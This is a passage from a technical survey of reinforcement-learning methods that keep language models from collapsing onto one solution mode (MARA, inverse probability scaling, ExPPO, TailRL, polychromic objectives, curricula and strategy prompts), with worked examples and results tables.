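GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the reward so that the target distribution gives all good outputs the same probability. The developer chooses a threshold τ, and outputs with at least that reward count as good. In each batch, the algorithm picks the good output with the highest base-model probability as the anchor, z. It leaves rewards below τ unchanged and gives every good output y the reward

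R(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

The target distribution G gives each output y a weight of π_ref(y) e^(reward/β). The new reward cancels π_ref(y), so every good output has the same weight, π_ref(z) e^(R(z)/β). If we treat A and B as single outputs and set β = 0.1, B's reward rises by 0.1 × ln 100, or 0.46. The target then gives 50% of the probability to each method and 0.02% to wrong answers.

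The bonus changes the end point of training more than its beginning. At the start, the policy still samples A 100 times as often as B, so the average gradient raises A's score at a rate of 0.090 and B's at only 0.0014. Without the bonus, B's rate would be 0.0009. The bonus also shrinks as β decreases, to 0.0046 at β = 0.001 and to zero without a KL penalty.

On a task where the model had to answer either 1 or 2, ordinary training nearly always settled on one answer. Many MARA runs learned to give both about equally often while still earning nearly the full reward. This worked with either a reverse or a forward KL penalty.

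GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended user requests, using a reward model and setting the threshold at an upper percentile of each batch's rewards. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that uses the average reward of the other samples as each sample's baseline.

| Model | Training reward | Test reward (different reward model) | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
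|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA had the best test rewards and the most varied wording, but RLOO had a slightly higher training reward. Measured with embeddings, the answers varied less in meaning in every trained model than in the base model, and MARA did not reduce that loss. The standard errors for distinct kinds of answer are about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version is clearly ahead of the other methods on that measure.

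The last experiment used a chemical language model, which writes molecules as text. The reward combined predicted binding strength with ease of synthesis, and the baseline was REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method for designing molecules. Across two tasks and two reward thresholds, MARA raised the average number of unique high-reward molecules by 4–12%, for example from 6,569 to 6,834 and from 1,098 to 1,235. The smaller gains are within the variation between random seeds. The number of structurally separate groups of molecules did not improve. At the lower threshold on one task, it was 59 for MARA and 67 for REINVENT.

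MARA found more molecules but not more kinds of molecule, perhaps because it equalises the probability of individual outputs rather than of modes. If one method can be worded in a thousand acceptable ways and another in ten, MARA's target gives the first method 100 times as much probability. The problem is worse with long texts, because a checker that checks only the final answer also accepts correct answers padded with irrelevant text, and there are far more long texts than short ones. A policy that fully reached MARA's target would mostly write padded answers, though real training runs stop long before then.

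### Dividing the reward by an outcome's frequency

If a developer can identify the modes, training can balance them directly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which divides the reward of each outcome by the policy's current probability of producing it. For a softmax policy over outcomes, the score of outcome i then changes at the rate

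rᵢ − pᵢ Σₖ rₖ

This is zero when pᵢ is proportional to rᵢ. The reward term no longer contains the factor pᵢ, which slowed down rare modes in the ordinary gradient. In the running example, A's score initially rises at a rate of 0.8 and B's at 0.998, so B catches up and the two methods end at 50% each.

In practice, the algorithm has to estimate pᵢ from the group. If an outcome appears m times among G samples, each occurrence gets its reward times G/m, so the outcome's total credit is G times its reward, however often it appears. For equal rewards, average credit is therefore proportional to an outcome's chance of appearing at least once, 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^G. With groups of eight, that chance is 57% for A and 0.8% for B, so the imbalance between them falls only from 100:1 to 71:1. Small groups therefore lose most of the correction for modes much rarer than 1/G.

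The method worked well when the number of valid outcomes was modest. The paper tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with many valid answers, such as finding every causal graph that fits some experimental results. The recovery rate is the share of all valid answers that appear in samples from the trained model.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
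| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

The causal-graph result comes from the best of 15 combinations of group size and lower limit on the estimated frequency. The others ranged from 17.6% to 42.2% and did not improve steadily as groups grew. Larger groups give better estimates, but they also give very large weights to outcomes that appear once.

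On the two molecule tasks that GX-Chen and colleagues used, inverse probability scaling raised the number of unique high-reward molecules at the lower threshold from 5,695 to 7,371 on the first task and from 1 to 1,478 on the second. On the second task, GX-Chen and colleagues' REINVENT baseline found 5,433 molecules, while the baseline for inverse probability scaling found only one. The set-ups must differ, so these numbers can't be used to rank inverse probability scaling against MARA.

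Inverse probability scaling also needs a rule for when two outputs count as the same outcome. Such a rule is available when the outputs are causal graphs or molecules. On a mathematics problem with a single correct final answer, solution methods A and B lead to the same outcome, so inverse probability scaling cannot balance them unless someone labels the solutions by method.

### Using a text's own probability as a sign of rarity

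Andre He, Daniel Fried and Sean Welleck avoid such labels in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025). They rank the samples in a group by their probability under the policy and give less probable correct answers a higher reward. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026), in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, use the same signal to adjust the GRPO advantage Aᵢ. Their method, ExPPO, replaces it with

Aᵢ + λ |Aᵢ| gᵢ uᵢ

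Here uᵢ lies between −1 and 1 and is positive if the answer is less probable per token than the group average. The weight gᵢ is the share of wrong answers in the group when uᵢ is positive, and the share of correct answers when it is negative. So ExPPO mainly gives extra credit to unusual correct answers when the prompt is hard, and mainly reduces the credit for common ones when it is easy. Because the strength λ is at most 1, the adjustment never makes a correct answer's advantage negative. A final rescaling keeps the total size of the group's advantages roughly the same.

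The adjustment scales with |Aᵢ|, so it is zero when every answer in the group is correct. ExPPO therefore helps method B only in groups that also contain wrong answers. Probability per token is also an imperfect sign of a rare method, since an oddly worded answer that uses method A may look rarer than a typical one that uses method B.

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and measured the share of problems solved at least once in 4 to 16 attempts, depending on the benchmark:

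| Training method | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.9% | 76.0% |
| GRPO | 38.1% | 59.5% |
| Rewarding the Unlikely | 37.8% | 73.7% |
| F-GRPO | 43.7% | 74.4% |
| ExPPO | 46.1% | 77.0% |

F-GRPO, a method from Plyusov and colleagues, gives less weight to prompts with high success rates. Each trained model's row comes from a single training run, so the small lead over the base model is weak evidence. In a comparison on Phi-3.5-mini with three runs per method, ExPPO solved 25.7% of the mathematics problems and Rewarding the Unlikely solved 21.7%.

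A task with countable modes gives more direct evidence. Jin and colleagues asked the models to make a given value from four kinds of coin, and counted the different correct combinations in 128 samples. Qwen2.5-7B found an average of 1.8 combinations after GRPO, 3.2 after F-GRPO and 4.2 after ExPPO. GRPO's low figure partly reflects its accuracy of 6.5%. F-GRPO and ExPPO had similar accuracies, at 35.5% and 33.5%, so ExPPO spread its correct answers over more combinations.

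They also show why a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, is a poor substitute. Suppose one policy gives two correct modes 49% and 1% and two wrong modes 25% each, while a second gives the correct modes 25% each and the wrong ones 49% and 1%. Both have the same entropy and accuracy, but only the second makes both correct modes easy to sample. An entropy bonus can also increase the variety of wrong answers. On the coin task, Qwen3-0.6B had an accuracy of 0.02% with the bonus and 98.4% with ordinary GRPO.

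### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) begin with the distribution that the developer wants. They train a policy to produce each finished object y with probability w(y)/Z, where w(y) is a positive weight based on the reward and Z is the sum of all the weights. Text generated from left to right has only one possible order of construction, so the standard loss, called trajectory balance, takes a simple form:

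L(y) = [log Z + Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎) − log w(y)]²

Training adjusts both the policy and an estimate of log Z. The loss is zero for every text only if the policy equals w(y)/Z.

Trajectory balance can use texts from any source because the condition for zero loss applies to each text separately, however often it appears. The minimum is the same for any sampling distribution that gives every text some probability. Suppose a person supplies a worked solution that uses B, and the policy's probability for it is far below w(y)/Z. The term inside the brackets is then negative, and an update makes the solution more probable. An ordinary policy gradient would need to correct for the solution not coming from the policy, and that correction is unreliable when the solution's source differs greatly from the policy.

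With samples from the current policy, this advantage disappears. If we treat the samples as fixed when we differentiate the loss, the average gradient is

2 · average of [log π_θ(y) − log w(y)] ∇ log π_θ(y) = 2 ∇ KL(π_θ ‖ w/Z)

The estimate of log Z drops out of the average update because ∇ log π_θ(y) averages to zero over the policy's own samples. This leaves the gradient of a reverse KL divergence. If w(y) = π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β), then w/Z is the target G, and the average update points in the same direction as the KL-penalised policy gradient. This update therefore also favours common modes over rare ones during training.

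FlowRL (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adapts GFlowNet training to language models and learns an estimate of Z for each prompt. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that FlowRL still minimises a reverse KL divergence. This fits the results on HypoSpace, where FlowRL recovered about as few of the valid answers as GRPO did. The evidence for GFlowNet-style training as a remedy is therefore strongest where the training can use samples that the current policy would not have produced.

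### Adjusting the penalty for missing part of the target

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) uses a target that removes wrong answers from the base model and keeps the relative probabilities of correct ones. This target is the limit of G as β approaches zero, so it gives A 99.0% and B 0.99% in the running example. The paper's method, α-DPG, is designed to stop training from making B rarer than the target, but not to make B more common relative to A.

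A parameter α sets how strongly the method corrects such shortfalls. If p(y) is the target probability, α-DPG replaces the reward with

min{[p(y)/π_θ(y)]^(1−α) − 1, M}

where M = 10 limits extreme values. As α approaches 0, the method minimises the forward KL towards the target. As it approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary REINFORCE. Suppose that training has raised A to 99.9% and reduced B to 0.01%:

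| α | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.007 | 10 (limited from 30) | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.004 | 8.9 | −1 |
| 0.75 | −0.002 | 2.2 | −1 |
| 0.999 | −0.00001 | 0.005 | −1 |

With α near 1, all correct answers get about the same reward, so training mainly removes errors and does little to restore B. A low α gives a large reward to B whenever the policy samples it, and to correct answers on prompts that the base model rarely solves. This favours pass@256 but leaves less of the update for raising pass@1 by removing errors on prompts that the policy already solves fairly often.

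Kruszewski and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They trained on about 10,000 theorems and drew 256 proofs for each of 200 test theorems:

| Training method | Theorems lost | Theorems gained | Raised from a 20–80% success rate to at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 24 | 3 | 62 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 16 | 6 | 53 |
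| GRPO, strong KL penalty | 3 | 4 | 34 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 3 | 7 | 26 |

A theorem counts as lost if only the base model proved it, and as gained if only the trained model did. Choosing α involves a trade-off, since the settings that lost the fewest theorems also made the fewest theorems reliably provable. The model trained with α = 0.25 had the highest pass@256 of all the methods tested. It also did better than Rewarding the Unlikely from k = 4 upwards, although that method had a higher pass@1. But α = 0.25 gained only four more theorems than it lost, and GRPO with a strong KL penalty came close.

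Kruszewski and colleagues attribute GRPO's losses to the reverse KL divergence, but their standard GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the divergence's direction. They leave open whether α changes the path of training or the best distribution the network can represent. The experiments cover one task and one base model. Without the limit M, training was unstable when α was about 0.5 or lower.

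DMPO, a method from Li and colleagues (May 2026), matches the policy to a target only within each group of sampled answers. It computes target shares from the rewards, computes the policy's shares from each answer's average log-probability per token, and adds the squared difference to the GRPO loss. Averaging per token hides most of the imbalance between answers. If two 500-token answers differ 100-fold in probability, their average log-probabilities differ by only 0.009, so their shares differ by about 1%. On optimisation problems presented as images, such as finding short routes, DMPO's answers reached 43.1% of a reference solver's quality, compared with 38.4% for GRPO and 38.9% for FlowRL. Li and colleagues describe DMPO's success rate of 61.9% as the highest, but their results give 62.7% for a method that trains on pass@k. Better single answers are indirect evidence of mode coverage,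 and DMPO's policy had lower entropy than GRPO's, so the matching term may help for reasons other than preserving several solutions.

### Training for success over many attempts

Developers who plan to sample k answers can train directly for pass@k. This training multiplies the ordinary gradient on each prompt by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, the rate at which pass@k rises with the success probability p, as in Chen and colleagues' slope argument. The multiplier is about k when successes are very rare and close to zero when the policy already solves the prompt reliably.

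MaxRL, a related method for rewards of 0 and 1, maximises log p, which multiplies the gradient of p by 1/p. Since 1/p is the sum of (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ over all k ≥ 1, this equals the sum of the pass@k gradients, each divided by k. With N samples, the sum stops at k = N and the multiplier becomes [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]/p.

| Probability of success | Average reward | Pass@8 | Pass@256 | Log-probability, 16 samples | Log-probability, exact |
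|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (second prompt) | 1 | 7.9 | 198 | 15.9 | 1,000 |
| 0.101 (first prompt) | 1 | 3.8 | ~0 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.9 | 1 | ~0 | ~0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Both methods give much more weight to the second prompt, which only B solves. On the first prompt, they multiply the gradients of A and B by the same number, so the ratio between A and B still grows as accuracy rises. Pass@k training slows down once the policy solves the prompt often, which limits further damage to B but leaves errors in place. In Kruszewski and colleagues' experiment, it improved pass@256 and hardly changed pass@1. In Li and colleagues' experiment, two versions reached 33.3% and 34.8% of the reference solver's quality, below GRPO's 38.4%.

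### Extending the idea to continuous rewards

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora et al., 2026) extends MaxRL to rewards that vary between 0 and 1. Let p(τ) be the probability that an output's reward exceeds a threshold τ. The average reward is the integral of p(τ) from 0 to 1. TailRL instead maximises the integral of log p(τ), which weights each reward level by 1/p(τ) and so emphasises levels that the policy rarely reaches.

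The algorithm divides one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the samples that exceed it. An output's total credit is

ω(r) = ∫₀ʳ dτ / (number of samples with reward above τ)

TailRL stops reinforcing an acceptable answer when the group contains a much better one. Suppose a group has one answer with a reward of 1, four with 0.5 and three with 0. Five answers exceed every threshold below 0.5, so each gets 0.1 from those thresholds. Only the best answer exceeds the thresholds above 0.5, so it gets another 0.5. Its total is 0.6, six times that of an answer with a reward of 0.5, although its reward is only twice as high. After subtracting the group average, the answers with a reward of 0.5 have an advantage of −0.025, while GRPO without division by the standard deviation would give them +0.125.

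TailRL can help B if B earns more than A. Suppose A earns two thirds and B earns 1. Under the ordinary gradient, A's score initially rises 64 times as fast as B's. With the exact TailRL gradient, it rises only 1.7 times as fast, but with groups of 16 it still rises almost 50 times as fast. As with inverse probability scaling, the group size limits the correction. If A and B earn the same reward, TailRL does not distinguish between them.

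The largest reported effect was in making C++ programs run faster. The reward was 0 for a wrong program and the speedup for a correct one, so copying the original gave a reward of 1. Before training, 74.4% of Qwen3-1.7B's programs were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. After training with GRPO or RLOO, the model almost always copied the input. With TailRL, it made more mistakes but reached an average reward of 2.92. The best of 1,024 attempts with TailRL was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original, compared with 0.98 times for GRPO and 0.96 for RLOO.

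TailRL's policy earned nearly three times the average reward of copying, so GRPO and RLOO failed to maximise the quantity they were designed to maximise. TailRL helped because it changed the path of training, and its higher average reward did not depend on selecting the best of many attempts.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues also varied the starting policy on text mazes. With groups of 16 samples, TailRL learned to find shortest paths even when the starting policy found them only once in 10,000 attempts, while GRPO and RLOO did not learn reliably. When the starting policy often found shortest paths, the three methods performed similarly. The reward gave partial credit for ending closer to the goal, so training could make progress before the policy found a shortest path.

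On a task that required clicking the right place in a screenshot, TailRL and RLOO had similar pass@1. But the TailRL model needed 4 or 8 attempts, depending on model size, to match the RLOO model's success rate over 1,024 attempts. The TailRL model also had a higher success rate with one attempt than the GRPO model had with 1,024, which suggests that GRPO had collapsed in this set-up. All these comparisons used updates without a KL penalty or other safeguards, so they do not show how much TailRL would add to a well-tuned training recipe.

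### Scoring a set of answers together

Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2026), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, reward variety explicitly. They draw several outputs for the same starting point and score them as a set:

(average reward of the set) × (diversity of the set)

Each output's advantage is its set's score minus the average score over sets. In the experiments, diversity was the number of distinct outputs divided by the size of the set, or zero if all the outputs were the same. A set of four A answers therefore scores 0, while a set of three A answers and one B scores 1 × 2/4 = 0.5.

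Wrong answers also count towards diversity. A set with two A answers, one B and one wrong answer scores 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.56. This is higher than the score for a fully correct set of three A answers and one B. Hamid and colleagues intend this, because an unsuccessful but unusual attempt may lead to a new solution. But if a problem has only a few correct methods, the objective can favour a policy that keeps making some mistakes.

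They tested the method on small simulated worlds in which an agent follows instructions such as opening a door and then picking up a ball. Two attempts counted as distinct if they visited different sets of rooms. The table gives the share of successful attempts after training on 50 layouts:

| Task | Pretrained | REINFORCE | PPO | Polychromic PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.2% | 80.2% |
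| Pick up an object | 21.4% | 39.8% | 33.4% | 63.2% |
| Sequence of instructions | 20.2% | 45.4% | 32.2% | 47.0% |
| Hardest mixed task | 20.6% | 33.4% | 38.8% | 45.2% |

At 160 attempts, REINFORCE and PPO solved fewer layouts than the pretrained policy, while polychromic PPO matched or beat the pretrained policy at almost every number of attempts. On the hardest task, polychromic PPO led the other methods by about 15 percentage points. To collect sets of attempts, it has to restart the environment from intermediate states, which is impossible in some settings and requires a lot of resources in others.

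*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents MoDA, which samples six answers to a prompt and gives the model a different role number for each. MoDA rewards an answer for differing in meaning from the most similar other answer, but only if a reward model scores it above a threshold based on the base model's answers, so that poor answers are not rewarded for variety. In 100 responses to a request for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for Qwen3-8B. The role numbers also change what the model samples, so this result does not show how much of the difference comes from the reward.

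### What one sampled success is worth

A group with seven A answers and one B shows which objectives favour a rare method over a common one. All eight answers are correct, and the table gives their advantages under the initial policy:

| Objective | Each A | B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, pass@k training, TailRL or ExPPO | 0 | 0 |
| MARA, β = 0.1 | −0.06 | +0.40 |
| Inverse probability scaling, with methods labelled | −0.86 | +6.00 |
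| Polychromic objective, average over sets of four | −0.04 | +0.25 |

The sizes depend on each method's scale, so the signs matter more. α-DPG also gives no preference at this point, because A and B are equally far below their target probabilities. It favours B once training has reduced B's share of the correct answers.

All of these advantages require B to be in the group, and 99.2% of groups of eight do not contain it. Without B, MARA has no rare success to compare with its anchor, inverse probability scaling has no frequency to divide by, and a set score has no second method to count. Trajectory balance can learn from an example that the policy did not produce, but the example has to come from another source.

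## What makes a first success in an unlikely mode more probable?

A developer has to change what the policy samples before training can reinforce a mode it never samples. Some methods do this using only the checker from ordinary training, while others need easier problems, alternative instructions or a worked solution. Outside information can make a first success far more likely, but the more of it a method uses, the less of the solution the policy generates on its own.

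| Method | What training needs besides the checker | What the finished model needs |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts on unsolved prompts | Only more computation | Nothing |
| Novelty bonus | A record of earlier answers | Nothing |
| Random changes to the weights | Nothing | Usually several altered copies of the model |
| Joining parts of different attempts | An environment that can return to earlier states | Nothing |
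| Curriculum | Related but easier problems | Nothing |
| Strategy prompts | Instructions that describe other strategies | Nothing, if transfer works |
| Milestone rewards | A reference solution | Nothing |
| Hints | Usually part of a reference solution | Nothing, if transfer works |

### Most hard problems stay hard

Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, trained Olmo 3 7B, an open base model, on mathematics and grouped the 30 AIME 2025 problems by how often the base model solved them. The base model failed all 32 attempts at each hard problem. It averaged 3.8% on the medium problems and 22.7% on the easy ones. Most of the improvement during training came from the easy problems, and at the end the model still failed all 32 attempts at most of the hard ones. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer.

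*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,200 steps and tracked 147 problems that the model had previously failed 64 times each. The vast majority never gave the policy anything to learn from. The test used eight attempts per problem at each checkpoint, so it would usually have missed a problem whose success rate had risen to 2%. However, a training group of eight would usually have contained no correct attempt at that rate either.

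Some of these failures occur because the answer reaches its length limit. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), the base model solved 24% of a set of hard training problems within 64 attempts, but 44% when answers could be up to 16,000 tokens long. *POPE* (2026), a paper on training with partial solutions, therefore allows attempts of up to 32,000 tokens before it classes a problem as hard. Raising the limit is probably the easiest way to get some first successes, and it needs no outside information.

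### Staying with unsolved prompts

Noukhovitch's remedy, Never Give Up, is to keep trying the prompts that the policy has not solved. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. For the second prompt of the running example, which only B solves, the average is 1,000 attempts. Persistence therefore helps only with modes that are rare but not extremely rare.

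Persistence also changes how much each prompt counts. Consider an ideal version that samples every prompt until it gets one success and then trains on that success. The success is a random draw from the policy's correct answers, each with probability π(y)/p, so the average update is

Σ (π(y)/p) ∇ log π(y) = ∇p / p = ∇ log p

where the sum runs over correct answers. This is the exact MaxRL update, which favours hard prompts but does almost nothing for B on the first prompt, where the first success uses A 99% of the time.

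*What Outcome RL Buys* describes a test in which training returned repeatedly to 60 of 353 hard problems, each of which the model had solved at least once in 32 attempts. The success rate on those 60 rose from 10% to 28%, or to 31% when training also replayed earlier answers. It did not improve on the other 293 or on a held-out set. The paper acknowledges that some benefit may have spread to problems that the model sometimes solved. Still, the result contrasts with Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzles, where successes on different problems added up because they taught the same skill.

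### Rewarding novelty

A count bonus adds a reward for answers that the policy has seldom given:

b(x, a) = c / √N(x, a)

Here N(x, a) is the number of times answer a has appeared for prompt x, including the current time, and c sets the size of the bonus. Yuda Song, Julia Kempe and Rémi Munos apply such bonuses to final answers in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025).

Suppose eight attempts all fail. Seven give the answer 12, which the policy has already given about 100 times, and one gives 15 for the first time. With c = 0.5, the bonus is 0.05 for each 12 and 0.5 for the 15. Under ordinary GRPO, this group would provide no learning signal, but with the bonuses each 12 has an advantage of −0.06 and the 15 has an advantage of +0.39. If the policy keeps answering 15 and the checker keeps rejecting it, that bonus shrinks too. The policy therefore tries one possible answer after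 another instead of repeating its most common wrong answer.

The bonus depends on the final answer alone, so it cannot distinguish A from B when both lead to the same number. A representation bonus can, at least in principle. It uses a vector h of the network's internal activations for each answer and rewards vectors unlike the earlier ones:

b(h) = c √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h), where Σ = λI + Σᵢ hᵢhᵢᵀ

The sum runs over earlier answers, I is the identity matrix, and the small constant λ ensures that the inverse exists. The bonus is large when h points in a direction that few earlier answers share. If h only marked which of several categories an answer belonged to, the formula would reduce to c/√(N + λ), which is again a count bonus. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Jens Tuyls and colleagues, 2025) takes h from the language model's hidden states. This helps B only if the hidden states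 differ more between methods than between wordings of the same method.

Both bonuses act on answers that the policy has sampled. They help an unsampled mode only indirectly, by making common mistakes less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else. To raise a mode's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand this way, training would have to remove answers that make up 99.9999% of the policy's output.

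Experiments with related methods fit this limit. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) studied a graph-search task on which the base model never produced a correct answer. Partial rewards, incentives for diversity and finer credit assignment all failed to get training started. The published notes *POPE Learning to Reason on Hard Problems via Privileged On Policy Exploration* also list an entropy bonus among the standard additions that failed on their hard problems. An entropy bonus spreads probability over tokens without tracking which answers have already failed, so the POPE result is only weak evidence against count and representation bonuses.

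### Changing the weights instead of the answers

Random sampling makes a new choice at every token, whereas a random change to the network's weights affects all the tokens of an answer. Changing the weights could therefore help the model reach a mode that needs many unusual choices in a row. If a mode needs ten such choices and the base model makes each with probability 0.1, it will produce the whole sequence about once in 10 billion attempts. If a weight change raised each probability to 0.5, the model would produce the sequence about once in 1,000 attempts.

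Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how often random changes help. They define the solution density as the probability that Gaussian noise added to the weights improves a model's score by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

where s is the score on a task, θ the pretrained weights and ε the noise. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the density rose with model size. The improved copies were mostly specialists, which gained on one task and lost on others.

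Gan and Isola's algorithm, RandOpt, makes many altered copies of a model, scores each on a small training set, keeps the best K and takes a majority vote of their answers. With K = 50, it matched or beat PPO and GRPO in most settings with the same training computation. But RandOpt voted over 50 answers in that comparison, while the PPO and GRPO models each gave one. On some tasks, a single copy did reasonably well. Gan and Isola also show in a small trial that distillation can reduce the computation needed to run many copies. They attribute part of the gain to better formatting.

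Copies are selected for average accuracy, so these results do not show that any copy solved problems the base model could not. A later paper makes it less likely that any did. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the model unchanged and added a random bias to its output scores. This matched or beat changing all the weights on most reasoning tasks. A random bias toward some tokens contains no mathematical knowledge, and Dufour and colleagues attribute the gains to varied outputs, selection and voting. Weight perturbation therefore looks more like another way to sample the base model than a way to find new modes.

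### Joining parts of different attempts

A policy may produce every step of a solution across its attempts but never all of them in the same attempt. Asadulaev, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that maximising average reward can make this worse. In their example, fragments A and B each earn a reward on their own. If the policy goes from producing each fragment in 30% of attempts to producing A in 90% and B in 5%, its average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.95. But the chance that a batch of 20 attempts contains B, which a solution combining the two fragments would need, falls from 99.9% to 64%.

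Their method changes how the algorithm combines alternative routes. The ordinary value of a state adds up the probabilities of all successful continuations. The new value is the log-probability of the single most likely one that has passed the check:

V(s) = max over verified continuations τ of log P(τ | s)

Log-probabilities add along a path, so the best path through a state is the best path to it followed by the best path onward. The two halves may come from different attempts. The TROPIC algorithm replays a joined path to check it, then trains the policy towards it.

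If a solution has d parts and the policy gets each right with probability ρ, a complete success takes about ρ⁻ᵈ attempts. For three parts at 5% each, that is 8,000 attempts. Finding the parts separately takes about 20 attempts each, or 60 in total.

Joining parts of different attempts can produce a first success only if some attempts start partway through. If every attempt starts at the beginning, a joined path can reach the goal only if one of the attempts already has. TROPIC works in deterministic environments that can return to an earlier state, so attempts can start from the middle. On four tasks, including the box-pushing game Sokoban and a simulated web shop, it beat the strongest on-policy baseline by up to 16 percentage points. The method is harder to apply to free text. Two attempts at a game can reach exactly the same state, but two written proofs almost never do, so someone would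 have to decide when two partial arguments have established the same thing.

### Starting with easier problems

On the graph-search task where every other remedy had failed, adding easier examples to the training set eventually let the model solve the original hard ones without being shown any solutions. The easier examples presumably required the same search procedure, which training could then strengthen until it worked on larger cases.

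Easy problems can also do harm. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, an early version of the POPE work, warns that the policy may get most of its signal from easy problems and sharpen on them, which makes hard problems less likely to improve. This warning is compatible with the finding that easy problems help if the effect depends on whether they train the skill that the policy lacks on the hard ones. Sun and colleagues also found that loosely related families of puzzles did not reliably help, and that many hard problems have no natural series of easier versions.

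Developers can try to make the easier versions themselves:

- *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites problems that a model has failed 64 times in less open formats, such as multiple choice. The model's accuracy rises, and after it trains on its own correct answers, some of the gain carries back to the original problems. With four options, a guess succeeds a quarter of the time, so a success in the easier format is weak evidence of valid reasoning.
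- *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) takes a verified solution to a hard problem, identifies a capability that it depends on, and writes a simpler problem that exercises it. Putting such a subproblem in the prompt substantially improved the model's success on the hard problem. A second model checks that the subproblem does not give the solution away.

MagicBeanStalk needs a teacher model that can solve the hard problem first. The best of its five teachers solved only 59 of 98 problems with one attempt at each.

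The curriculum with the largest reported gain in pass@k also uses a teacher model. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sort problems by how many attempts the current model needs to solve them, up to a limit of 256. They pick ten problems that the model solves after slightly more than 32 attempts and ten just outside the limit. The teacher writes solutions to these 20 problems, and the model trains on those solutions before GRPO continues on problems of suitable difficulty. The cycle runs three times.

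Across five models and three mathematics test sets, average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points above the base models', while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. This is good evidence that a trained model can solve more problems than its base model with the same number of attempts. However, the main comparison changes both the teacher's solutions and the order of problems, so it cannot separate their effects. In addition, two of the three test sets are AIME papers, on which lucky guesses are fairly common with 256 attempts.

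### Asking for another strategy

A method that is rare on one problem can be common on others. In the running example, B might be a geometric argument that the base model often uses on other problems but rarely on this prompt. An instruction to use geometry would then make B much more likely without telling the model anything about the solution.

Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, looked for such strategies in the Qwen2.5 models' own answers. They grouped the answers by the models' internal activations, which gave seven candidate strategies, and kept the five that an instruction could reliably elicit. On a given problem, the models nearly always used one dominant strategy. When every attempt in a group had failed, switching to the best alternative solved more problems than using the dominant strategy or ordinary sampling with the same budget.

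To find out which instruction helps on which problem, the training method Problem-Strategy Rollout Allocation (PSRA) first makes two attempts with each of five instructions and two with none. It then allocates the remaining attempts where they are most likely to produce a mixture of right and wrong answers. Suppose its initial estimate of one instruction's success rate is 25%, weighted as if it came from four earlier attempts. After two failures, the estimate falls to 17%. Four more attempts would then have a 44% chance of including a success, and PSRA compares that figure with the gain from using those attempts elsewhere.

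PSRA solved 26% of the initially unsolved problems, and GRPO solved 17%. With no strategy instructions at test time, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 36.9% on mathematics after PSRA, 34.6% after GRPO and 33.9% before training. The instructions come from the model's own repertoire, so they cannot supply a method that the base model never uses on any problem. Changing the wording alone may not be enough either. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) found that, for robot-control models, prompts chosen for their success in trials worked better than random paraphrases.

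### Rewarding milestones on the way to a solution

A reference solution gives training much more information than a final answer does. One careful way to use it is to keep it away from the policy and let it affect only the reward. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, have a language model extract the intermediate results from the reference, such as the lemmas of a proof. The policy then attempts the problem as usual. Each segment of its answer earns a reward equal to the number of new milestones it reaches:

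r_t = φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)

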